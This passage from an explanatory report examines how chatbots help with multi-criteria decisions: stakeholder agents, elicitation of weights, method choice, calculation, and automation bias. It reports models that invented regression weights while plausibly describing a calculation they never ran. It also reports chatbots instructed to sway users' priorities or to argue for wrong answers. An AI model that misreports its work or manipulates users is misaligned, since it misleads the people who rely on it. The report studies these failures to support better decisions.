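In the clinic study, the smallest model (4 billion parameters) played three members of staff at an outpatient clinic. The intake agent's role stressed timely access for patients, the provider agent's role stressed a sustainable workload, and the scheduler agent's role stressed efficient use of capacity. Each agent rated the importance of three criteria from 1 to 9: patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime. Its weights were its average ratings divided by their sum.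 The agents responded to ten invented descriptions of the clinic, each in a normal version, one with longer waits and one with more overtime. For comparison, they also gave ratings without any description. With 20 repetitions, this made 2,400 responses.

At first the agents responded sensibly to changes in conditions. They rated waiting time 0.5 to 0.7 points higher when waits were longer, and overtime 1.7 to 3.0 points higher when there was more overtime. Their weights also reflected their roles. In all four conditions, each of the three agents gave the criterion tied to its role clearly more weight than the other two agents gave it on average.

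The agents then saw one another's ratings and revised their own over three rounds. They exchanged only numbers in one protocol, and also reasons and objections in another. For comparison, a formula without any language model moved each rating 35% of the way towards the group's average in every round.

| Role differences | Clearly positive | Unclear | Clearly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
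| After exchanging numbers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging numbers and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After averaging by formula | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A difference is reversed if, for instance, the intake agent first gave waiting time more weight than the other agents did but ended up giving it less. The formula necessarily kept all 12 differences, because it narrows the gaps between ratings without changing their order.

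Discussion also made the agents respond less to the clinic's circumstances. The average rise in the overtime rating fell from 2.5 points to 1.0 after the agents exchanged numbers, and to 1.3 after they exchanged arguments. In the later rounds, 96% of the valid arguments referred to something another agent had written. In the version with longer waits, only 9% of the valid turns cited waiting time, the only figure that had changed. Discussion didn't reliably lead to agreement either. In the version with more overtime, the agents' weights were about twice as far apart afterwards as before.

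To find out whether this matters for decisions, Boresta and colleagues scheduled seven patients in a five-hour session. They compared the schedule that is best under the agents' average weights with a more cautious one, the solution of

min over schedules x of [ max over plausible weights w of (w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + w₃f₃(x)) ]

f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the waiting, idle time and overtime that a schedule causes, so lower totals are better. The plausible weights are those within the range that the agents gave, excluding the extremes. The cautious schedule has the best worst-case result across these weights. It differed from the schedule based on average weights in 10 of 16 comparisons. In one comparison, the average-weight schedule caused 50 minutes of waiting and 6 minutes of overtime, while the cautious schedule caused 23 minutes of waiting and 16 minutes of overtime. The two schedules can differ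 even when the agents' weights are good, so this count measures how much the uncertainty matters, not how wrong the agents were.

The same comparison shows why importance ratings aren't yet weights. Before adding up the criteria, the researchers divided minutes of waiting by 120 and minutes of overtime by 60. The agents' average weights were almost equal, at 0.405 for waiting and 0.418 for overtime, so a minute of overtime counted about twice as much as a minute of waiting. If the researchers had divided both by 60, a minute of each would have counted almost the same, and the schedule with 23 minutes of waiting would have come out best under the average weights. The researchers acknowledge that the result depends on these scales. A rating from 1 to 9, whether from a model or a person, doesn't determine how much of one criterion to trade for another.

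#### The emergency department

The other study used pairwise choices instead of ratings. Models with 9 and 27 billion parameters took the perspective of a patient, a physician or an operations manager and chose between configurations of a minor injuries unit. Each configuration had an average waiting time for the emergency department and weekly opening hours, and shorter waits required longer opening hours. The models compared all 55 pairs of the 11 configurations in both orders.

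From the choices on 24 pairs, the researchers estimated how the models traded one outcome against the other:

P(shorter wait chosen) = σ(θ₁ × Δw − θ₂ × Δc + γ × z)

Δw is how much shorter the wait is under the option with the shorter wait, and Δc is how many more opening hours that option takes, both on a common scale. z is 1 if that option comes first and −1 if it comes second. σ turns the result into a probability. The implied weight of waiting time is θ₁ ÷ (θ₁ + θ₂), and γ measures how strongly the model favours the option presented first.

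The researchers then checked whether this formula predicted choices on the other 31 pairs better than one based only on the order in which the options appeared. It clearly did in 2 of 6 cases, both with the 27-billion-parameter model, in the roles of patient and operations manager. The smaller model chose the first option 86% to 90% of the time. In 6 of 30 additional tests, it chose an option that was worse on both outcomes, always when the better one came second. The larger model never did this, but it picked the same configuration in both orders for only 29% to 61% of the pairs.

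The weight estimates were correspondingly imprecise. For the smaller model as patient or physician, the estimate ranged from 0 to 1, so its choices were compatible with any weight. The most precise estimate, for the larger model as operations manager, ranged from 0.58 to 0.80, which makes a minute less waiting worth between 6 and 17 extra opening hours a week. Allowing for the uncertainty changed the chosen configuration in 5 of 6 cases. With the larger model as patient, the change cut 18 opening hours a week and lengthened the average wait by about a minute.

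The study used invented clinics and small models from a single family. The larger model did better than the smaller one, and the leading models of late 2026 may depend much less on the order of the options. A bigger limitation is that the study had no human weights for comparison. It tests whether the simulated preferences are internally consistent, and Boresta and colleagues say that it doesn't test whether real patients or physicians share them. An agent could therefore pass every test with preferences that no patient has.

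Simulated stakeholders are still useful for rehearsal. The office could ask a chatbot to argue the case of an employee who dreads training, and see whether B still wins with that employee's likely weights. If it asks for several such roles, it should collect their answers separately, since a discussion among them may remove the differences it wanted to see. It should then ask the real employee, who is available to answer. For people who can't be asked, such as future patients, a simulation may be better than leaving them out, as long as the report on the decision labels it as a simulation.

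### Preferences that form along the way

Psychologists have good evidence that a user's preferences are often less settled than facts that a chatbot can get right or wrong. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews two decades of experiments in which people's preferences depended on how the researchers asked for them.

In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players chose between a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a bet with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but of those who chose the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the long shot. Economists who suspected a flaw in such experiments repeated them with better incentives and other controls, and found the same pattern.

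Slovic explains this mainly by *compatibility*, meaning that a feature gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. People asked for a price concentrate on the amounts of money. The effect also appeared in an experiment without gambling, where 74% of people preferred 1,600 dollars in a year and a half to 2,500 dollars in five years, yet 75% put a higher price on the later payment.

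If a chatbot asks the office how many euros a security point is worth, the office may give cost more weight than if asked to choose between B and C. Neither question reveals the true weight, because the office may not have one yet. It is therefore safer to use prices to check swing weights than to rely on prices alone. When the answers differ, the office has to think about which one it stands by, which is part of forming its preference.

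None of this makes preferences arbitrary. The office may be quite sure, for example, that it can't afford 150,000 euros. Some economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same kind of choice repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. An office that buys software every five years has none of those conditions, so its answers are likely to depend on how somebody asks the questions.

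### Whether chatbots shift priorities

Three experiments show that conversations with chatbots can move people's priorities, though none of them used swing weights or a decision like the office's.

The task closest to weighting comes from Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They asked 299 Americans to act as a mayor and divide a budget among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, much as the toaster family divided its 100 points. Participants could then revise their plan after discussing it with GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who talked to the conservative version moved 5.7 percentage points away from education and 5.5 towards veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version moved 6.6 points away from public safety and 5.0 towards education.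 Almost half of the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget. Participants who noticed that the model was biased were still influenced by it.

The chatbot in that experiment could use any argument, but *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) kept the facts the same and changed only the values the chatbot appealed to. GPT-4-turbo discussed US defence spending with 336 people in 2024. One version stressed domestic needs such as schools and health care and argued for less spending, another argued for more, and a third was neutral. On average, people's preferences moved in the direction of the version they talked to. But a third of the conservatives who talked to the version arguing for cuts became more committed to their original view, as did over half of the liberals who talked to the version arguing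 for more spending. Of the 514 people recruited, 178 dropped out, so the exact proportions are somewhat uncertain.

Both experiments used old models instructed to push participants. People who open an ordinary chatbot don't usually face that, so the most recent experiment is the most relevant. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to act as a "thinking partner" that never recommends anything or argues for a value. The 200 participants wrote advice for three people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. For the second dilemma, 150 participants first talked to one of the models, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. After each dilemma, everyone filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

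The conversations moved people towards personal goals, mainly achievement and status, and away from social ones. Compared with the readers, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a measure built from six-point ratings, a small to medium effect. It was similar for all three models, and people's opinion of the chatbot didn't predict it. The effect had practically disappeared by the next dilemma, which people faced without a chatbot.

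Rahman and colleagues can't say whether the conversation itself or the extra few minutes of thinking caused the shift, and they didn't record whether people gave different advice. But even a short-lived shift matters if the user fixes the weights while it lasts, as when someone talks through a decision with a chatbot and sets the weights at the end of the same session. Setting them before the conversation, or going over them again the next day, takes almost no extra effort.

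### A chatbot that asks

When a chatbot supplies weights, it replaces the user's preferences with its own guess. It can still influence the answer if it asks the user for weights instead, but the user then has to produce the answer and can see the question.

The chatbot sometimes chooses for the user instead of just asking about their priorities. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests models on 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as which type of life insurance to buy. Normally the models almost never chose for the user. When their memory contained a note that the user likes short answers, a Gemini model named an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of its answers and a DeepSeek model in 33%. Other models did this much less often. One did it in only 3% of answers, but a request in the prompt to "keep it simple" raised its rate to 30%.

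An AI can also ask poor questions about weights. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), the instructions for a travel-planning agent let it ask how important one feature is at a time, but forbid questions about trade-offs between features. Single-feature questions are easy to answer, but they invite range neglect, because the user can't tell whether price matters without knowing how much the trips differ in price.

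Sometimes the user can't answer even a good question. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. All of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Current chatbots seem poor at giving this help. With simulated users who also had to learn what they wanted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led them to the right product only 27.6% of the time after five turns, compared with 94.3% when it received the full preferences at the start. So before the chatbot asks the office to rate the swing from 4 to 8 in security, it should explain what a supplier with a 4 typically lacks. Because the explanation will influence the rating, it should come from the rating agency's own description where possible.

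The wording of the question makes a large difference:

| Question | Effect |
|---|---|
| "How important is security to you?" | Leaves out the range, so the answer doesn't determine a weight |
| "Most offices put security first. Do you agree?" | Suggests the answer |
| "Which would you improve first: cost from 120,000 to 60,000 euros, training from 10 days to 2, or security from 4 to 8?" | Gives the ranges and leaves the answer open |
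| "Would you pay 36,000 euros a year more to have C and not B?" | Compares the weights with a real choice |

The last two work best in that order. *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that people choosing between possible replies from a shopping assistant preferred questions about features early in the conversation and concrete products later, once they had a clearer idea of what they wanted. Naming a real supplier too early also brings in the office's other feelings about that supplier.

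If the office wants the chatbot's own weights too, it should write down its own first, then ask for the chatbot's and have it explain them in euros. In the example, the two sets differ by 14,000 euros per security point. B stays ahead of C until a point is worth 12,600 euros, so the office only needs to decide whether it would pay that much for a point, and doesn't have to settle on an exact figure. The chatbot can help by explaining what the money would buy.

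## Choosing the method and doing the calculation

The office now has facts, scores and weights, and a chatbot can turn them into a result in seconds. The result also depends on the rule that combines them. So far this has been the weighted sum, which the office never actually chose. With the same facts and the same weights (0.5 for cost, 0.3 for training and 0.2 for security), each of the three suppliers can win:

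| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | B, with 61 points against 50 each for A and C |
| Most important criterion first, the others only to break ties | A, the cheapest |
| Weighted sum, but only for suppliers with a security rating of at least 7 | C, the only one left |

All three calculations are correct. They differ in what they assume about the office, so choosing between them is a value judgment.

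### Whether a strength can make up for a weakness

A weighted sum lets strengths offset weaknesses. Under the office's weights, A's deficit against B is equivalent to 13,200 euros a year. If A's price fell by more than that, A would overtake B, even with 10 days of training and the lowest security rating.

That is the right result if the office would accept such a trade-off. But if its insurer won't cover customer data held by a supplier rated below 5, a minimum rating of 5 rules out A whatever its price. The office can check the insurer's limit. With a minimum of 7, chosen because it sounds safe, C would win the contract without any discussion of cost.

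Removing A also changes the ranges. B is now the cheapest supplier, and C is the best on the other two criteria. If a chatbot rescales the scores but keeps the old weights, B's 11-point lead disappears and both suppliers get 50. With weights corrected for the narrower ranges, B leads 61 to 39.

Methods differ in how much of this offsetting they allow. *Generalised framework for multi-criteria method selection* (Wątróbski, Jankowski and colleagues, 2018) classifies 56 methods partly on this basis. The rule that applies criteria in order of importance allows none. The ELECTRE family, which compares options in pairs, allows some, and certain versions let the user set a veto.

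### Why methods disagree

Wątróbski and colleagues list four reasons why methods can rank the same data differently. The methods use weights differently, define the "best" option differently, and rescale the data in ways that alter the effect of the weights, and some add parameters of their own.

Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, applied nine methods to one table of five options and three criteria. Four methods ranked option A2 first, four ranked A4 first and one ranked A1 first. A4 is the best of the five on one criterion and the worst on the criterion with the largest weight, so its rank depends on how a method handles such extremes. VIKOR, which ranked A1 first, also factors in each option's largest single shortfall, and A1's is on the criterion with the smallest weight. One of the methods that ranked A4 first did not use the weights in the version shown.

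Rescaling can distort weights without anyone noticing. TOPSIS, which measures each option's distance from an ideal and a worst option, normally begins by dividing every number by the square root of its column's sum of squares. For the office's data, this leaves a range of 0.38 for cost and 0.72 for training. Once these are multiplied by the weights, the move from worst to best counts 0.190 for cost and 0.216 for training. B still wins, but training now counts for more than cost, even though the office gave cost 100 points and training 60.

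In other methods, a weight works like a number of votes. One option beats another if the criteria on which it leads have enough combined weight, however small each lead is. With the office's weights, every pair of suppliers ties, because cost has half the votes and the other two criteria together have the other half.

Specialists mix up these kinds of weight too. In *Proper and improper uses of MCDA methods in energy systems analysis*, Cinelli, Burgherr and colleagues (2022) judged that close to 60% of 56 published case studies used an unsuitable method. The most common fault, found in 14 studies, was to derive weights with AHP or a related method and then use them in a different method, such as TOPSIS. Three of the researchers had developed the software they used to judge the studies, so the figure partly measures agreement with their own rules. Still, a chatbot trained on the published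 literature may well suggest this combination, because it probably appears often in its training data.

Some apparent disagreements between methods are mistakes. *A Comparative Analysis of Multi-Criteria Decision-Making (MCDM) Methods* (Nguyen, Pham and Vu, 2025) ranked 30 Vietnamese banks by four methods. Two methods agreed almost perfectly with an existing rating, and the other two almost exactly reversed it. The paper attributes the reversal to how those two methods rescale data, but dividing a column by a positive number can't reverse its order. The data were ranks, where 1 is best, and the published scores fit a calculation that treated higher numbers as better. The arithmetic was otherwise sound, and it put the country's worst-rated bank first. The paper also reports a rank correlation of about −1.03, which is below the minimum possible value of −1.

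### What to settle before asking for a method

According to Wątróbski and colleagues, people usually choose a method because they know it or have software for it, and then adapt the problem to fit. Similarly, a chatbot is likely to recommend whichever method appears most often in its training data. *Widely Used Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods* (2026) ranks methods by visibility and adoption, and states that the ranking does not measure quality.

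The software that Cinelli and colleagues used takes a better approach. *MCDA Methods Selection Software (MCDA-MSS)*, a free website, asks about the problem first and then narrows down a list of 205 methods. It is meant for experienced analysts and teachers, and many of its questions would baffle an office manager. A chatbot can put the main ones in plain language. The first four questions below are based on the website's, and the last is there because scores and rankings can shift when the options change:

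| Question | The office's answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Do you need a winner, a full ranking or a sorting into classes? | A winner | Most methods will do |
| Can a good score always make up for a bad one? | Yes, but not below a security rating of 5 | Add a minimum requirement |
| Does the value of one criterion depend on another? | No | Adding up scores is acceptable |
| What judgments can you give? | Comparisons of moves from worst to best | Use a method that needs such weights |
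| Could the options change later? | Yes, another supplier may bid | Fix the ends of each scale now |

These answers lead to a weighted sum with a minimum requirement. The office should answer the questions before it sees any ranking. Otherwise, it could pick the method that favours the supplier it already likes.

Wang and Rangaiah recommend trying several methods, which is a useful test if all of them fit the office's answers. The choice among them doesn't matter if they give the same result. If they rank different suppliers first, the office has to find the assumption that causes the difference and decide whether it holds. Counting how many methods rank each supplier first doesn't resolve the disagreement, because some methods are closely related and others rest on assumptions the office has already rejected.

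### Rules that live in a chat

A chatbot also has to apply its chosen method consistently. Bohanec tested this in 2025 with the hiring table and the DeepSeek-r1 and Llama models mentioned earlier. Their first tables were complete and monotone, but the version both displayed let strong communication make up for too little leadership, so an excellent communicator who lacked leadership counted as "acceptable".

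Bohanec wanted a veto, so he told the models that ability should be unacceptable whenever communication was poor or leadership was "less". Both models changed the three cells that broke this rule and left the other nine alone. For a small table, an ordinary sentence was enough to replace the model's generic preferences with the user's. Larger tables of up to 24 rules usually took several rounds, and the models sometimes dropped rules he thought were settled.

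The models had trouble keeping track of even the small table. Bohanec had named the first version T0 so that the models could refer back to it, but Llama changed its contents between creating it and displaying it as a grid. When he asked whether the corrected table was monotone, DeepSeek correctly said yes, but Llama said no after quoting the correct definition.

The least visible errors appeared when the models restated the rules. Both did this correctly at first, though a little wordily. Bohanec then told them they could use "better than or equal" and "worse than or equal" to shorten the rules. Llama produced four rules that no longer matched the table. Applied in order, they get three of the twelve combinations wrong, and no candidate can be rated "acceptable". A manager who read only the short version would probably approve it. DeepSeek's rules stayed correct, but a small logical flaw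 appeared in its decision tree.

These were modest models even in 2025, and Bohanec notes that newer versions were already reducing the problem of changing contents. His more lasting point is that someone who works this way has to supervise every step, which takes more knowledge of the method than dedicated software normally requires.

### AHP from start to finish

Han and colleagues had models carry out the whole of AHP, from criteria to final choice, in a study from September 2026. The 60 questions in their main test came from law. One asks what type of trademark "Salt" is for packages of sodium chloride (the answer is "generic"). The models either answered directly or followed one of four AHP procedures:

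| Procedure | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 73.3% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| All AHP steps in one prompt | 78.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Three prompts, one per step | 70.0% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| Separate agents with fixed roles | 61.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Agents that the system creates itself | 81.7% | 65.0% | – |

GPT-4o-mini gained from two of the procedures and lost from the other two. The other three models, Qwen, Llama and Mistral, always did worse with AHP than without it. The researchers conclude that such procedures help models that can follow the steps reliably and hinder those that can't. This is plausible, but GPT-4o-mini's best result was only about five more correct answers out of 60. The gain came almost entirely from one task, identifying the function of paragraphs in court decisions. On trademarks, it did slightly worse than when it answered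 directly.

In another test, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen each re-ranked the top ten universities from two official rankings. Using AHP brought two of the four results closer to the official order and moved the other two further away.

People also found the procedure hard, and 12 of the law students' 20 annotations were unusable. A chatbot may offer to adjust inconsistent answers until they pass the consistency test. This does little harm if the answers came from a model, but if they came from the office, the office should see which ones changed and by how much.

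The legal questions have correct answers, so the study shows whether AHP helps a model reason. It can't show whether a model's weights would suit an office, because there is no official answer to compare them with.

### In text, in code or in a file

A chatbot can do the calculation in three ways. It can work through the numbers in its reply, write a short program and run it, or prepare a file for software that somebody else has built and tested.

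Calculating in text is the riskiest option, and it is how ChatGPT made the addition error in the electric car study. A program adds correctly, and anyone can run it again on the same data. With a file, the software that reads it also sets the method, so ChatGPT couldn't have replaced the buyer's rules with an average, as it did in the same study.

| Error | In text | In code | In a file for tested software |
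|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum | Possible | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Weights or rules change between prompts | Possible | Possible if the model retypes them | Only if somebody replaces or edits the file |
| A different method from the one agreed | Possible | Possible, but visible in the code | Unlikely |
| Cost treated as "more is better" | Possible | Possible | Possible if the file says so |
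| Wrong price or weight | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The error to watch for is a wrong formula coded correctly, because the program still runs without an error message. If the office's program treats a higher cost as better, supplier C scores 100 on every criterion and wins with a total of 100. In this case the mistake is visible because the most expensive supplier should not get a perfect score.

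Other mistakes look more ordinary. Han and colleagues print a formula for AHP weights that divides by row totals instead of the usual column totals, probably because of a misprint. A program that followed it would almost exactly reverse the weights for the Pennsylvania hospital, though they would still add up to 1. The patients' weight would fall from 0.637 to 0.106, society's would rise from 0.105 to 0.633, and the institution's would barely change, from 0.258 to 0.260.

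A correct formula can still produce weights that differ from the ones intended. Bohanec asked his models to derive the weights of communication and leadership from the hiring table by regression, which fits a straight-line formula to the table. In the fitted formula, each step up in communication adds 0.433 to ability and each step up in leadership adds 0.625. Scaled to add up to 100, these numbers favour leadership by 59 to 41. DEXiWin, the dedicated program, favours communication by 51 to 49. Multiplying each number by the steps on its scale before scaling, three for communication and two for leadership, gives DEXiWin's result. Bohanec's request didn't mention this multiplication, so a model could have followed it exactly and still reversed the order.

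Ready-made libraries avoid some of these problems. *Enhancing Decision Analysis with a Large Language Model* (2024) presents pyDecision, a Python library of decision methods. The library does the calculations, and ChatGPT comments on the results. According to PyPI's *pyDecision* page, the current version also has an interface that requires no programming.

Someone still needs to read the comments critically. When several methods produced different weights, one of ChatGPT's suggestions was to average them. This makes little sense if the weights mean different things, as Cinelli and colleagues show they often do. The paper itself warns that ChatGPT can misinterpret the finer points of a method.

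Exact calculation also doesn't correct poor inputs. Boresta and colleagues describe an earlier procedure in which several copies of a model act as experts and propose weights. The procedure removes outliers and moves the remaining weights towards the average until a measure of agreement settles. A computer can do this without error, but the agreement it reports comes largely from these adjustments.

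No one seems to have compared the three arrangements on the leading models of late 2026. Svoboda and Lande got correct AHP results from GPT-4 with code in early 2024, so arithmetic is unlikely to be the main problem now. In 2026, Doc2AHP also used a fixed procedure to set the weights, while GPT-5.2 supplied the comparisons. Offices need to know whether a current model picks the right formula when the user describes the decision loosely, but neither study tested this.

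The office needs only a spreadsheet to compare three suppliers on three criteria. The chatbot can write the formulas, and the office can read them because each one is short and sits next to the number it produces. A specialised program is worth using for DEX models and large AHP hierarchies. The chatbot can draft the input file, but the user should open it in the program and check the criteria, directions and weights before running the analysis.

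### A fluent account is not a record

People often check a chatbot's calculation by asking how it got the result, but the reply may describe the method perfectly without describing what the chatbot did. In Bohanec's study, the models explained the regression method correctly and advised him to use a regression calculator. They then made up the weights without running a regression or saying where the values came from, and scaled them correctly to add up to 100.

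This can happen because a language model writes its explanation the same way it writes everything else, by producing text that fits the conversation. It can produce a plausible account of a regression whether or not it has run one. Bohanec had expected the wrong numbers. He considers the explanations a bigger problem because they were convincing enough to mislead the user.

Dividing the work into labelled steps doesn't ensure that the weights determine the choice. Han and colleagues say their system of separate agents multiplies scores by weights, adds them up and chooses the highest total. But in the version with fixed roles, the last agent's printed instructions are only to identify the best alternative and briefly explain the choice. The agent sees the weights and may use them, but the instructions don't require it to calculate a total. A reader who sees criteria, weights and a reasoned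 choice could easily assume that the weights produced the choice.

A record consists of the inputs, the formula or program that ran, and its output, saved so that another person can run it again and get the same number. For the office, that is the spreadsheet with its formulas. If the chatbot uses code, the office should save the code and raw output as well as the chatbot's summary, because the chatbot writes the summary afterwards and can misquote a total or describe a different formula from the one that ran. The summary is still useful for learning how the method works and for noticing when the chatbot has understood the question differently from the office.

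## Over-reliance on advice: how it is measured and what reduces it

Over-reliance means accepting advice more often than its quality warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it is a behaviour rather than an attitude. A manager may distrust a chatbot and still copy the criteria weights it suggests because a meeting is about to start. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking it, or to miss what it fails to flag.

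### Two kinds of error and two measures

An error of *commission* means acting on wrong advice, for example if the chatbot gives 4.4 training days for supplier B, the written offer says 2.5, and the office enters 4.4. An error of *omission* means missing a problem because the aid didn't mention it, for example if the chatbot's list of criteria leaves out data export and nobody at the office thinks of it. Omissions are a particular risk with lists of criteria and options, where a gap is hard to notice. The experiments described here mostly measure commission, which is easier to test because researchers can plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it.

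The simplest measure is the share of initially correct judgments that wrong advice overturns:

share overturned = (judgments that were correct and became wrong after wrong advice) ÷ (all correct judgments that met wrong advice)

Suppose ten employees know that C has a security rating of 8, and a chatbot tells all of them that it is 6. If three change their answer, the share is 30%.

For numbers such as weights, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

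weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

The weight of advice is 0 if a user ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. A user who first gives the cost criterion a weight of 0.5, sees a suggestion of 0.3 and settles on 0.4 has a weight of advice of (0.4 − 0.5) ÷ (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.5.

That would be enough to change the office's decision. The office's own weights for cost, training and security were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chatbot suggested 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The table shows what happens as the office moves its weights towards the chatbot's.

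| Weight of advice | Resulting weights | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | **61** | 50 |
| 0.3 | 0.44, 0.3, 0.26 | **60.4** | 56 |
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 0.36, 0.3, 0.34 | 59.6 | **64** |
| 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 59 | **70** |

An office that goes slightly more than halfway chooses C. It may feel that it has merely taken the chatbot's view into account.

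The measure is undefined when the advice matches the initial value, as with the training weight here. It also doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

### From cockpits to clinics

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, says autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because people became complacent. It quotes Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who argued in 1999 that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about the information they have.

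Much of the later evidence comes from medicine. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), found that clinicians abandoned correct judgments for wrong computer advice at rates of 6% to 11%. According to *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

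### Recent experiments with wrong advice

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with estimates from an AI image-recognition network. About half of the AI's estimates were accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. For half of the images, a countdown gave the participants ten seconds.

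The AI made their estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample reaches 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 judgments made with AI, participants moved their estimate across that threshold to the side the AI's estimate was on. This corrected an error in 29 cases but replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38, so the advice did slightly more harm than good at the threshold. Similarly, a chatbot could improve most of an office's figures but get wrong the one that decides between B and C.

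The 38 reversals correspond to the 7% automation bias rate that Rosbach and colleagues report. Time pressure didn't make reversals more frequent, but it made the errors larger. The wrong estimates were off by 28 points on average with the countdown and by 19 without it.

The average weight of advice was 0.51, close to the point at which the office would switch to C. A regression on the same data gave a somewhat lower figure, 0.44 for the AI's estimate against 0.55 for the participant's own. Both may overstate the AI's influence. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so the study can't separate its effect from the ordinary variation between two estimates made two weeks apart. The 0.51 also comes from a version of the measure that ignores direction:

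|final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

Suppose a user sets the cost weight to 0.5, receives a suggestion of 0.3, and responds by raising the weight to 0.6. The usual formula gives −0.5, which correctly indicates that the user rejected the advice. This version gives 0.25, as if the user had partly accepted it.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 questions each. The physicians could then change their answers after seeing one from CORA, a system that is based on the language model Llama-4 Scout and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a physician who had answered correctly saw a wrong answer from CORA, and in 17 of those (35%) the physician gave up the correct answer.

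This figure can't be compared directly with the 7% among pathologists because the two have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all judgments made with AI, including those where the AI was right and those that the participant had already got wrong. Calculated that way, the dermatologists' rate is 17 out of 736, or 2%.

Training in AI doesn't eliminate over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from mid-2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six cases with optional access to GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for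 the group with unaltered recommendations. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to the medical research digest NEJM Clinician.

All of these people received advice as a finished answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people discuss the advice with the AI. In the first of their four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then talked about five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that in the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. After each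 conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer. Students switched in 95% of cases if the model had been right in the previous four conversations, and in 61% if it had been wrong in all four. Guessing would explain much of this, because the researchers had chosen the question each student felt least sure about, and random switching would have produced a rate of about 40%. But students were no more likely to switch when the model was right than when it was wrong. Their accuracy on the fifth question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

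Unlike ordinary chatbots, GPT-4.5 had instructions to persuade. None of these four studies used a leading model from late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so users will see wrong advice less often, but they won't necessarily get better at noticing it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

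### Experts, and good advice that goes unused

People also reject advice that would have helped them. In the dermatology study, physicians who were wrong received a correct answer from CORA 171 times and ignored it 61 times. Under-use was more common than over-reliance, since there were only 17 harmful reversals. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes a radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

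Studies disagree on whether experts show automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. Even among studies in which the computer suggested one alternative and the human decided, some found the bias in experts and others didn't. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect such contradictions arise because studies describe their tasks and users too vaguely to be compared.

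Experience seems to help, as the more experienced pathologists moved less towards the AI's estimates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

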